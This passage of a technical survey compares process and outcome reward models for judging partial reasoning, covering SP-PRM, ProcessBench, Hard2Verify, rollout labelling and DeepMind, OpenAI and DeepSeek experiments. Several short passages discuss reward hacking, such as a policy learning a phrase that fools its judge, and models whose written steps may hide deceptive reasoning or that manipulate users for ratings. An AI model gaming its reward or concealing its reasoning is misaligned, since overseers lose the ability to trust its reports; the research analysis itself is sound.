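Xie and colleagues propose a standard for judges of openings, which they call *score consistency*. If one complete answer scores at least as high as another, then each opening of the first must score at least as high as the opening of the same length from the second. Writing r for the score, y¹ and y² for the two answers, and y¹₍ₜ₎ and y²₍ₜ₎ for their first t tokens,

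r(y¹) ≥ r(y²) implies r(y¹₍ₜ₎) ≥ r(y²₍ₜ₎) for every t.

They prove that a judge with this property leads a step-by-step search to the answer it scores highest. Every opening of that answer scores at least as high as any other opening of the same length, so a search that always keeps the highest-scoring continuation will follow that answer to its end.

The condition causes a problem when the same opening can lead to very different answers. Suppose opening A leads to an answer that scores 9 four times out of five and 3 otherwise, while opening B always leads to an answer that scores 6. The condition requires A to score at least as high as B because 9 is more than 6, and B to score at least as high as A because 6 is more than 3. The two openings must therefore get the same score, although A usually leads to a better answer.

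The tie also invalidates the proof, because a search that cannot distinguish A from B may choose B and never reach the answer that scores 9. Under the condition, A can score higher than B only if every answer that begins with A beats every answer that begins with B. This is almost never true of short openings, because a language model can continue a good opening badly or a poor one well. A judge that satisfies the condition would therefore have to give nearly all short openings the same score.

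Other standards avoid this problem. A judge could score each opening by the best answer that can follow it, giving 9 for A and 6 for B. A step-by-step search would then find the best answer, even though this judge violates score consistency. If the language model will write the rest without further guidance, the average score of the answers it would produce is more useful. This average also favours A, by 7.8 to 6. Sun and colleagues recommend training reward models to predict this average, called the opening's value, and expect such models to be much more accurate for early stopping.

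### Training a judge on openings

In practice, Xie and colleagues use their condition only as a rough guide for training. Their method, SP-PRM, cuts both complete answers in a pair at the same random points (about five per pair) and trains the reward model to score the better answer's opening higher, so no one has to label the openings.

When outcomes overlap, these training pairs contradict one another. In the example above, A's opening belongs to the better answer in 80 percent of pairs and to the worse one in 20 percent. The training loss treats the difference between two scores as the log odds that the first answer is better, so the loss is smallest when A scores log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, more than B. Because the judge cannot satisfy the condition, it learns how often answers with a given opening win, which is useful information.

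SP-PRM also filters its pairs of openings with a larger reward model trained on complete answers. This model scores both openings, and the method discards the pair if the opening of the worse answer scores higher. The remaining pairs get more weight when the larger model is more confident, meaning that its two scores are further apart. A pair whose scores differ by 3 counts about three and a half times as much as one whose scores differ by 0.5.

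Xie and colleagues added the filter because the opening that leads to the better answer is not always the one people would prefer to read. The two judgments are separate, like the value and correctness of a step in a proof. The filter keeps only the pairs on which the larger model's judgment of the openings agrees with the final result. It therefore removes openings that look poor but lead to good answers, the cases that could teach a judge to look ahead.

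After training, agreement with human rankings at 50 tokens rose from 60 to about 65 percent. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated the guided answer at least as good as an unguided one, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HH-RLHF. The last column shows results for SP-PRM without the filter and weights.

| Method | What the judge scores | Original reward model | SP-PRM | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
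| ARGS | each token | 52.7% | 55.3% | 47.7% |
| Beam search | each token | 59.0% | 61.3% | 57.3% |
| Beam search | chunks of 30 tokens | 66.0% | 70.3% | 62.0% |
| CARDS | segments | 65.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |
| Best-of-64 | complete answers | 70.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% |

SP-PRM improved every method in the table, but the largest gain was for best-of-64, which never scores an opening. On grade-school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model, best-of-8 also gained more than any method that scores openings, rising from 50.5 to 61.0 percent correct. Much of the benefit must therefore come from a better judge of complete answers. The extra training used examples from the task itself, which may be enough to explain why the judge improved. Scoring openings more accurately may also have helped, but these results don't separate the two effects.

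Without the filter and weights, a judge trained on openings did worse than the original reward model in 11 of 12 cases, across two language models and six search methods. Answers also became repetitive. Asked for a recipe for scrambled eggs with tomatoes, a model guided by this judge ended with "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." The judge had learned to favour openings that tend to belong to better answers, but a search that selects every token by its score can produce text unlike any of those answers.

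### Right and wrong solutions partway through

Mathematics is a firmer standard than people's preferences because the final answer is either right or wrong. Nath and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of right and wrong solutions and tested it after each tenth of a solution. They measured *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

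The standard reward model generally improved as it saw more of the solution, but with marked drops along the way. Nath and colleagues also trained a second model with an added objective, which makes the model's internal representation of an early point in a correct solution similar to that of a later point in the same solution and different from those of points in a wrong one. This model improved more steadily and stayed ahead at most stages. On complete solutions, it scored 0.852 against the standard model's 0.805 on GSM8K, and 0.708 against 0.618 on MATH. The standard model was only modestly better than guessing on complete MATH solutions, so it would be surprising if it judged half-finished ones well.

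Like explained variance in the previous section, this measure pools different problems, so a judge can do well on it simply by recognising which ones are easy.

The team's second test does compare solutions to the same problem. The team also used the new model's representations to score every token by how closely the solution so far resembles the end of a typical right solution. For each problem, the team took 50 solutions, discarded any whose score ever fell below zero, and chose the answer by a vote among the rest.

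| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the vote, all solutions | 84.8% | 55.6% |
| Accuracy of the vote, after discarding | 86.0% | 59.6% |
| Solutions discarded | 35.9% | 65.6% |
| Tokens saved by stopping at the first negative score | 25.5% | 55.6% |
| Right solutions, before discarding | 74.9% | 40.2% |
| Right solutions among those kept | 84.0% | 52.0% |

The filter improved the vote and would have saved more than half of the tokens on MATH, but it also discarded many correct solutions. Out of every 100 solutions to MATH problems, about 40 were correct before filtering. The filter kept about 34 solutions, of which about 18 were correct, so it discarded more than half of the correct solutions and nearly three-quarters of the wrong ones. These figures are approximate because they treat averages over problems as if they described a single problem. A vote among 50 solutions can tolerate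 such losses, but an overseer who applied the same rule to a single correct attempt would probably stop it.

Nath and colleagues also suggest that the token scores can locate errors. In one of their two examples, the score drops where the solution multiplies the price of a dozen donuts by the number of donuts in a dozen. Both examples come from solutions the filter discarded, so they don't show how often the score also drops at correct steps. The number of correct solutions the filter discarded suggests that such drops are common.

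## Tests of whether judges can find a wrong step

If a judge's scores drop at a wrong step, a trainer could use them to find where an attempt went wrong. A few examples can't establish that the scores drop in the right places, so a proper test needs many solutions in which people have already found the errors. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,400 of these, and most later work on process reward models reports a score on it.

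### How experts marked the first error

Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first step with an error in each solution, or recorded that there was none. Errors included miscalculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications. The experts did not judge the steps after an error, because it is unclear whether valid algebra on a wrong number should count as correct.

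Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, and the team kept the solution only if three people gave the same verdict. The team discarded about 30 percent of solutions. The experts had reference solutions because without them they hesitated whenever they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
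| First three experts agreed, solutions with an error | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| First three experts agreed, solutions without one | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| Right answers with an error in the working | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

The agreement figures cover only the solutions the team kept. If the team also discarded 30 percent of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the first three experts agreed on only about a third of the original flawed solutions. The test therefore leaves out many of the disputed cases a judge would meet in training.

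A judge gets a flawed solution right only if it identifies the exact step that is wrong, and gets a flawless one right only if it finds no error. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy a on flawed solutions and its accuracy b on flawless ones, 2ab/(a + b). A judge that approves every solution scores 0 percent on flawed solutions and 100 percent on flawless ones, so its F1 is 0 even though its two accuracies average 50 percent.

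Some process reward models output a number for each step, so the tester has to choose a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. For two Skywork models, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With that threshold, the larger model reported errors in 58 percent of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions. Choosing the threshold on grade-school problems may partly explain the model's low score.

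### Scores at launch and since

The best process reward model available when the benchmark launched scored 42.1. Zheng and colleagues trained one on PRM800K, the human step labels released by Lightman and colleagues, and it scored 56.5. General language models did better than these process reward models when asked to find the first error. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. These models can work through a solution in writing before answering, while a standard process reward model returns its scores immediately.

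Zhang and colleagues soon released process reward models with 7 and 72 billion parameters that scored 73.5 and 78.3. Their Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was still the strongest overall in the comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that a judge trained without step labels beat the prompted language model it learned from by 8 to 14 points. *LSR-Ben* (2026) applies the same scoring to nine areas of logic and science.

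o1-mini scored near 88 on ProcessBench in 2024, which left little room to separate strong models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test built from 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. A step fails if it is wrong, lacks sufficient justification or depends on an earlier mistake.

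| Judge | F1 on ProcessBench | F1 on Hard2Verify, finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |

GPT-5 did best on Hard2Verify, with a score of 69.7. Pandit and colleagues found that weak judges fail by approving nearly every step. When Llama-3.3-70B judged each step separately, its accuracies on correct and wrong steps had an average of 54.3 and a harmonic mean of 18.4. Only accuracies of about 98 and 10 percent fit both figures, so it approved nearly all the correct steps and caught about one wrong step in ten. By the same calculation, the 72-billion-parameter process reward model caught about 22 percent of wrong steps.

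Newer models can err in the opposite direction, by being too strict. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), models judge each proof as a whole, so the scores aren't comparable with those above. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, all but one because it was too strict, and accepted 112 invalid ones. A much smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

Being better at proving theorems did not make a model a better judge on this benchmark. On one part of it, GPT-5.5 proved 62 percent of the statements and GPT-5.2 proved 37 percent, but they scored 58.0 and 58.6 as judges. This is an exception to the close relationship between reasoning and judging ability reported in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025).

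One promising approach splits the judge's task in two. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), one component proposes possible errors in a proof, and another checks whether each is real and serious. The model gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging proposed errors. These are different tasks, so verdicts on whole proofs may not improve by as much. Any error that the first component misses also goes unchecked.

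### Three sources of step labels

Labels for training a process reward model can come from people, a language model checking each step, or rollouts. Zhang and colleagues trained a judge on each kind. The rollout and language-model labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, while the human labels came from the 264,000 samples left in PRM800K after removing overlap with the test problems.

| F1 on ProcessBench | Rollouts | Language model | People |
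|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.0 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
| MATH | 47.3 | 49.5 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.4 | 39.4 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 19.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |
| Average | 40.1 | 46.5 | 56.5 |

The judge trained on rollout labels was the best on school problems and by far the worst on olympiad problems. The judge trained on human labels did best overall with less than a third of the data, even though all of its labels came from MATH problems. The human labels were for different solutions, so comparing them with the other labels is less controlled than comparing rollout labels with the language model's labels.

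Rollout labels do so badly on hard problems partly because they count a step as good if any of eight rollouts succeeds. As the first section showed, this rule accepts many prefixes that will probably fail. It also rejects many sound steps. If the policy succeeds only 5 percent of the time after a sound step, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.95⁸, so the step gets a bad label about 66 percent of the time.

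Longer solutions are more likely to contain a mislabelled step. Suppose the policy's chances of success after the first three steps of a flawless solution are 5, 5 and 20 percent. The probability that all three steps get good labels is 0.34 × 0.34 × 0.83, or about 9 percent. In the other 91 percent of cases, at least one correct step is labelled as an error.

With more rollouts, the sound step would be more likely to get a good label, but so would wrong steps. With 64 rollouts, a sound step with a 5 percent chance of success gets a good label 96 percent of the time. But a wrong step that the policy repairs in only 2 percent of attempts would pass 73 percent of the time, up from 15 percent with eight rollouts. A stricter rule would reject more sound steps. Requiring two successes out of eight would reject the sound step 94 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of stricter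 thresholds, and both ProcessBench scores and best-of-8 accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

Their results on flawless OlympiadBench solutions fit this account. The judge trained on rollout labels reported an error in 59 percent of them, while the one trained on a language model's labels for the same training solutions did so in 3 percent. But rollout labels don't always make a judge too strict. Another judge, trained on an older set of rollout labels called Math-Shepherd, approved 94 percent of the flawless solutions but found only 7 percent of the errors.

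To fix this, Zhang and colleagues used *consensus filtering*, keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the language model placed the first error at the same step. About 40 percent of the data remained. A judge trained on the remaining data did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the language model's labels. The filter therefore made training more efficient, but they still had to label every solution both ways. They used the same method for the models they released.

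Xie and colleagues' work on noise-aware learning corrects labels one at a time. A language model reads a rollout that reached the right answer, and marks the original step wrong if the rollout had to go back and fix a flaw in that step. This catches wrong steps that were labeled correct because the policy repaired them, but it can't correct the label of a sound step from which every rollout failed.

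Rollouts also take a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 hours of processor time to label roughly a million steps with eight rollouts each. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports that a judge trained on a different automatic signal beat one trained on rollout labels in all four parts of ProcessBench.

### A judge that estimates its own reliability

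In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li and colleagues keep the rollout labels but train the judge to report how far to trust each score. For every prefix, their BetaPRM outputs a predicted chance of success μ and a *concentration* κ. Together these define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is. A high κ makes the curve narrow. Its standard deviation is

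σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) ).

Training rewards the judge for giving a high probability to the number of rollouts that succeeded. Suppose it predicts μ = 0.30 and none of 16 rollouts succeeds. With κ = 100, the judge gave that result a probability of about 0.5 percent, so its penalty is large. With κ = 4, it gave 11 percent, so its penalty is much smaller. If five of the 16 succeed, the judge does better with the more confident κ = 100, which gives that result 19 percent, than with κ = 4, which gives it 9 percent. The judge therefore learns to be confident only about the kinds of prefix for which its predictions are usually close.

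Li and colleagues say that ordinary training, which uses the success ratio as a target, may overfit to sampling noise. But this noise also averages out under the ordinary loss if there are enough similar prefixes. The more distinctive benefit of their method is that it estimates how wrong the judge may be about a particular prefix.

The team trained judges from four base models on mathematics problems with images. In best-of-16 selection, BetaPRM was 1.3 to 3.4 points more accurate on average than a standard process reward model. Part of this gain may come from a new selection rule, which subtracts a penalty for each very uncertain step. The team also used the reliability estimates to decide when to stop sampling and which uncertain prefixes to continue. This reduced token use by 17 to 34 percent and slightly improved accuracy.

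BetaPRM was hardly better than the standard model at finding wrong steps. On a test with human step labels, its overall score differed from the standard model's by −0.6 to +1.2 points. This is expected, because κ measures how well the judge predicts the success of rollouts. If the policy reliably repairs a certain kind of mistake, the judge can confidently and correctly predict that the attempt will succeed, and still miss the mistake.

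### How best-of-N selection can flatter a judge

In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-8 test, the three judges finished in the reverse order, although only one percentage point separated the first from the last. All three did worse than a simple majority vote among the eight answers.

Best-of-N selection counts only the final answer, so a judge can lose points for marking down a right answer reached by flawed reasoning, but not for missing the flaw. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite an error. The judge trained on PRM800K found the wrong step in 38 percent of these solutions, averaged over the four collections, and one trained on Math-Shepherd found it in only 4 percent. Of the process reward models tested, only the two that the team released found the wrong step in more than half.

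Zhang and colleagues also checked which step received each judge's lowest score. Developers usually score a whole solution by multiplying its step scores or taking the lowest, so the lowest-scored step affects the result most. For four open process reward models, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 percent of solutions. The researchers conclude that tuning a judge for best-of-N selection turns it into something close to an outcome reward model.

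The final scores may also be low because a judge trained on rollouts learns to predict success, and its prediction should be lowest once a wrong answer has appeared. Zhang and colleagues' own results support this, since such judges chose answers best when only the last step's score counted. Either way, unfinished work has no final step, so a judge that relies on one can't help much.

Two of the team's 72-billion-parameter models show how little best-of-N selection can reveal about finding errors:

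| Judge | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 68.9% | 38.9 |
| Process reward model | 69.3% | 78.3 |

The process reward model scored twice as high at finding errors, but improved answer selection by only 0.4 points. Liu and colleagues also warn that a judge with high accuracy on a fixed test may not be useful for selection, search or training.

### What judges do without the question

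A judge might also do well on such tests by recognising what good solutions look like, without checking that they answer the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering what the judge could see. The researchers deleted the question, replaced it with a different one or changed its numbers. They also removed the first half of the steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer. They then compared the judge's score for each altered version with its score for the original.

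Deleting the question changed the scores least, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. Changing the numbers in the question had a large effect, especially on GSM8K. The table shows the average accuracy of best-of-N selection over four sets of problems under some of these alterations. The Skywork judge chose among 16 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the other two judges chose among eight answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

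| What the judge sees | Skywork process reward model | Llama outcome reward model | Llama process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67.4% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| No question | 67.2% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| No first half of the steps | 66.4% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| No second half of the steps | 64.5% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| A different question | 64.7% | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| No judge, one answer | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

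Xu and colleagues conclude that judges check whether a solution is consistent and do not understand how it follows from the question. Deleting the question supports the claim about consistency, at least for the Skywork judge, which lost almost none of its benefit. The Llama judges lost about a quarter of theirs. But solutions often restate the question, so a judge may be able to work out most of it even after it is deleted.

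The other changes to the question are weaker evidence. If the question now mentions 30 apples instead of 12, a solution to the original is wrong, so a good judge should score it differently. If the question is replaced with a different one, every solution is wrong and there is no best one to choose. Neither change would have affected a judge that ignored the question.

The test that removes the second half of each solution is the most relevant to unfinished work, because the judge then scores a prefix. In that test, the Skywork judge's choices were hardly better than taking a single answer. The Llama judges kept 60 to 75 percent of their benefit, perhaps because the small model they were judging often goes wrong early. A judge's ability to pick out the better half-finished solutions therefore also depends on the problems and on the model that wrote the solutions.

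### Errors that later steps repair

The solutions in ProcessBench average between five and nine steps, and its scoring ignores everything after the first error. Hard2Verify's solutions are polished proofs, where an error should count against the whole proof. Neither set of solutions resembles the reasoning of a model that tries an approach, notices a mistake and goes back. When Yang and colleagues had such a model solve AIME problems, its solutions averaged 26 steps and used words like "reconsider" about 12 times each.

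They collected two sets of solutions that reached the right answer. In one, every step was correct, and in the other, the model made errors and later corrected them. They then measured how often existing process reward models recognised the solutions as correct.

| Judge | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

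A judge meant to find wrong steps is right to give a wrong step a low score, even if a later step corrects the error. But this can mislead when the step scores are combined into a score for the whole solution. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the common methods, multiplying the step scores for some judges and taking the lowest for others. If a judge gives 0.98 to each of 26 steps, the product is 0.59. If it instead gives one of those steps 0.10 for a mistake that the next step fixes, the product falls to 0.06. A solution with an uncorrected error could easily score higher if the judge lowers the score for that step only slightly.

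Yang and colleagues therefore had a reasoning model label every step, using the rules in the first section, which credit a step that repairs an error. Labelling steps this way requires a capable model. When people checked the labels, they accepted 96 percent of those from o1, but only 73 percent of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 67 percent of those from GPT-4o.

A judge trained on 1.7 million of these samples did best on the team's own test, which has a label for every step in 800 solutions. The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of *precision*, the share of approved steps that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct steps that the judge approves.

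| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' judge | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.634 | 0.972 | 0.768 |
| Trained on Math-Shepherd labels | 0.613 | 0.994 | 0.758 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.523 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.936 | 0.351 | 0.512 |

The judge in the third row approved almost every step, so its precision suggests that about 60 percent of the steps were correct. Approving every step would therefore score about 0.75, and the Qwen judge scores barely higher. The last two judges are too strict and reject nearly two-thirds of the correct steps. The new judge's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because o1 helped label the test and the same model wrote the solutions for training and testing.

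Labels after the first error may not have caused the difference. Yang and colleagues also trained a judge only on steps up to the first error, adding more solutions to give it the same number of labels. In best-of-64 selection on MATH problems, the two judges tied at 79.2 percent. On AIME, the judge with the later labels scored 23.3 percent against 16.7, a difference of two problems out of 30. Including the later labels did provide more training data from each solution, which matters when long solutions take a lot of compute to produce.

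Catching an error early can be worthwhile even if the model would eventually repair it, because the repair takes time. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to compare several first steps and continue only from the good ones. This reduced the computation needed to produce answers by up to 70 percent without lowering accuracy.

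## Experiments comparing step feedback with final-result feedback

A judge that finds wrong steps is useful for training only if a policy learns more from its scores than from a check of the final answer. DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023, and later papers often cite the results together. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, cites both as evidence that process reward models are more reliable than outcome reward models. But DeepMind found little difference in final answers, and OpenAI trained only judges.

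### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used a 70-billion-parameter language model and the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and also the *trace error*, the share of right answers with at least one mistake in the working. A program can count wrong answers, but people had to read the working, so two raters checked 200 right answers from each model.

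For final-result feedback, the team had the model write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it to imitate the ones with the right answer. They gave this version only five worked examples, in its prompt. For process feedback, they trained the model to imitate the solutions people had written for GSM8K. They also trained an outcome reward model and a process reward model, and used each to choose among finished solutions and to pick examples for further training.

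| Training | How the team chose the answer | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then own with right answers | majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Own solutions with right answers | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Own solutions the outcome reward model preferred | outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
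| Human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two rows have almost the same share of wrong answers, but the model trained on final results reached far more of its right answers through faulty reasoning. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. If a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, the trace error rates are 7.9 and 4.8 percent, a difference of about six solutions that could be due to chance. If it counts when either rater saw it, the rates are 31.7 and 18.0 percent, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

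Final-result feedback needed much less human-written text, one to four tokens per problem instead of hundreds. It also did little damage to reasoning that was already sound. When the team added it after training on human solutions, wrong answers fell by two points and the trace error barely changed.

The models in the first two rows also learned from different examples. One imitated people's solutions and the other imitated its own, so some of the gap may come from the quality of the examples rather than the kind of feedback. Nobody scored individual steps in either case.

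The outcome reward model had learned only from final answers, yet training on the solutions it preferred cut the trace error from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. On individual steps, its predictions matched human step labels 85 percent of the time and its own training labels only 77 percent. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the model cannot predict a later mistake from a sound early step. But the pattern was similar when the team looked only at the last step. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in fields other than mathematics, where bad steps can more easily lead to good results.

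In one part of the study, the team trained a policy using judgments of unfinished work. At each step, the policy proposed 96 continuations, the process reward model picked one, and the policy continued from it. The team then trained the policy to imitate the resulting solutions. The table compares this method with other ways of further training the model that had learned from human solutions. No judge helped choose the answers scored in the table, so the differences come from the policy itself.

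| Further training on | Wrong answers, single attempt | Wrong answers, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.1% | 22.3% |
| Solutions with right answers | 35.0% | 20.2% |
| Complete solutions the outcome reward model preferred | 31.2% | 17.8% |
| Steps the process reward model preferred | 34.4% | 17.6% |

Step feedback helped, but no more than feedback from an outcome reward model, which scored complete solutions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label type, because the process reward model had human labels for only 1,560 solutions, so the team started it from a copy of the outcome reward model. Training also lasted at most five rounds, and the team kept whichever round gave the fewest wrong answers, which would hide any later decline caused by the policy exploiting its reward model.

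Uesato and colleagues also tried using a reward model to pick each step as the model answered a question. In early experiments, this gave 1 to 2 percent more wrong answers than letting the model finish all its solutions and then choosing one.

### Competition problems and 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI thought the DeepMind team had used too little step feedback to see its advantage. They hired people to label steps in solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH. After discarding quality-control items and unfinished work, they had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. This dataset, PRM800K, covers nearly 50 times as many solutions as the DeepMind labels.

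Labellers had to match the researchers' judgments on at least 75 percent of 30 trial questions before they could start. They saw the correct final answer to each problem but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one method.

The labelers stopped at the first wrong step in each solution. This kept costs down and made the comparison fairer, because both kinds of feedback then indicate that every step of a correct solution is right. For a wrong solution, step feedback adds only the location of the first error. As a result, the process reward model was never trained on prefixes that continue past a mistake, although today's reasoning models write many of these.

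The team then had the GPT-4 model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and used each judge to pick one. Lightman and colleagues report that the process reward model picked a right answer for 78.2 percent of the problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4 percent, and a majority vote for 69.6 percent. The process reward model's lead over the outcome reward model grew as the number of solutions increased. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the three methods scored 72.9, 63.8 and 61.3 percent, in the same order.

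These two judges were trained on different solutions. The outcome reward model's training set was about ten times as large and consisted of ordinary samples, while the process reward model's labellers had mostly seen wrong solutions that an earlier judge had rated highly. The team therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Three judges were trained on the same solutions, one with the large model's score for each step, another with its judgement of the whole solution, and the third with only a check of the final answer.

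The judge with step scores did best at every size of training set, and the one with only answer checks did worst. Part of the advantage of step feedback therefore comes from rejecting solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which a verdict on the whole solution can also do. The rest comes from locating the error. (The theorem of Jia and colleagues allows for this, since it says only that learning from final scores needs at most polynomially more attempts.)

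Lightman and colleagues attribute the DeepMind result to its scale. In their own data, a small amount of step feedback also led to performance similar to that from a large amount of final-result feedback. Problem difficulty probably matters too. In ProcessBench, solutions with right answers contained errors much less often on GSM8K than on MATH, so a right answer is better evidence of sound reasoning on GSM8K, the easier set.

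### What choosing among finished solutions leaves untested

The OpenAI team did not use its judges to improve the model that wrote the solutions, though it called doing so a natural next step. Its results therefore provide little evidence about which kind of feedback produces the better policy, and even less about feedback on unfinished work.

One reason is that the judge scored complete solutions, by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step was correct. If it missed an error in step 3 but gave the odd result in step 8 a low probability, the product was still low and the solution lost. An overseer who has to reward step 3 before step 8 exists can't use the later step to make up for missing the error.

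Selection also limits the damage from a judge's blind spots. Suppose one solution in a million contains a phrase that fools the judge into giving a top score. The chance that any of 1,860 solutions contains the phrase is about 0.2 percent, so best-of-N selection will almost never return such a solution. But a policy that is rewarded for the phrase during training can learn to write it every time.

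### Rewarding reasoning that people endorse

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI also presented step feedback as a safety measure. They argue that a final result is only a stand-in for good behaviour, and that a model may learn to get the result in ways nobody would approve of. Step feedback rewards the reasoning directly, and should also make it easier to follow, because people have to understand a step before they can approve it.

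Safer methods sometimes make a model less capable, and researchers call this loss an *alignment tax*. Lightman and colleagues concluded that step feedback has a negative alignment tax, since it also improved results. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which sounds like a policy learning to solve problems. In the experiment, however, step feedback trained only the judge. The researchers did not measure how accurate a policy trained on those rewards would be, or whether it would reason in ways that people endorse.

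The DeepMind figures offer a little evidence on the first point. When the process reward model chose among finished solutions, the trace error was 3.5 percent for the model trained on human solutions and 3.8 percent after further training on steps the judge preferred. Any gain in sound reasoning from training on step feedback was too small to see beside the gain from selection.

Uesato and colleagues also point out that a model's written steps need not be the reasoning that produced its answer, since most of that reasoning may happen inside the network. They consider this especially important where a model might deceive people. Step feedback would then make the written steps acceptable without necessarily changing the underlying reasoning. Mathematics is also an easy test of the safety argument, because faulty reasoning usually hurts the final answer. The argument matters most where bad conduct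 is rewarded, for example if an assistant can raise its satisfaction ratings by manipulating users.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose training relied on final-result feedback. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how an experimental version, R1-Zero, learned without human examples of reasoning. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program compared each answer with the known one or ran it against test cases. A smaller rule-based check covered formatting. Over training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

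DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version in Nature, gives the company's three reasons. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Checking whether a step is correct is also hard, because labels from models may be poor and labels from people are too expensive at scale. Finally, DeepSeek writes that a learned step judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the judge to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

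DeepSeek still found such judges good at ranking finished answers and helpful in guided search, but concluded that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation. This is compatible with the OpenAI result, which came from ranking finished answers.

DeepSeek's position did not change between the preprint and the Nature paper. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the preprint and lists the same reasons, and Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* dates the Nature paper to September 17. Both versions present the failure as DeepSeek's experience, not as proof that the method can't work.

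Of these reasons, the difficulty of labelling steps has better support than the difficulty of defining them, because the judge trained on rollout labels did badly on the olympiad problems in ProcessBench. Defining a step is awkward but manageable, since SHAPE and CARDS cut the text where the model is unsure of its next token.

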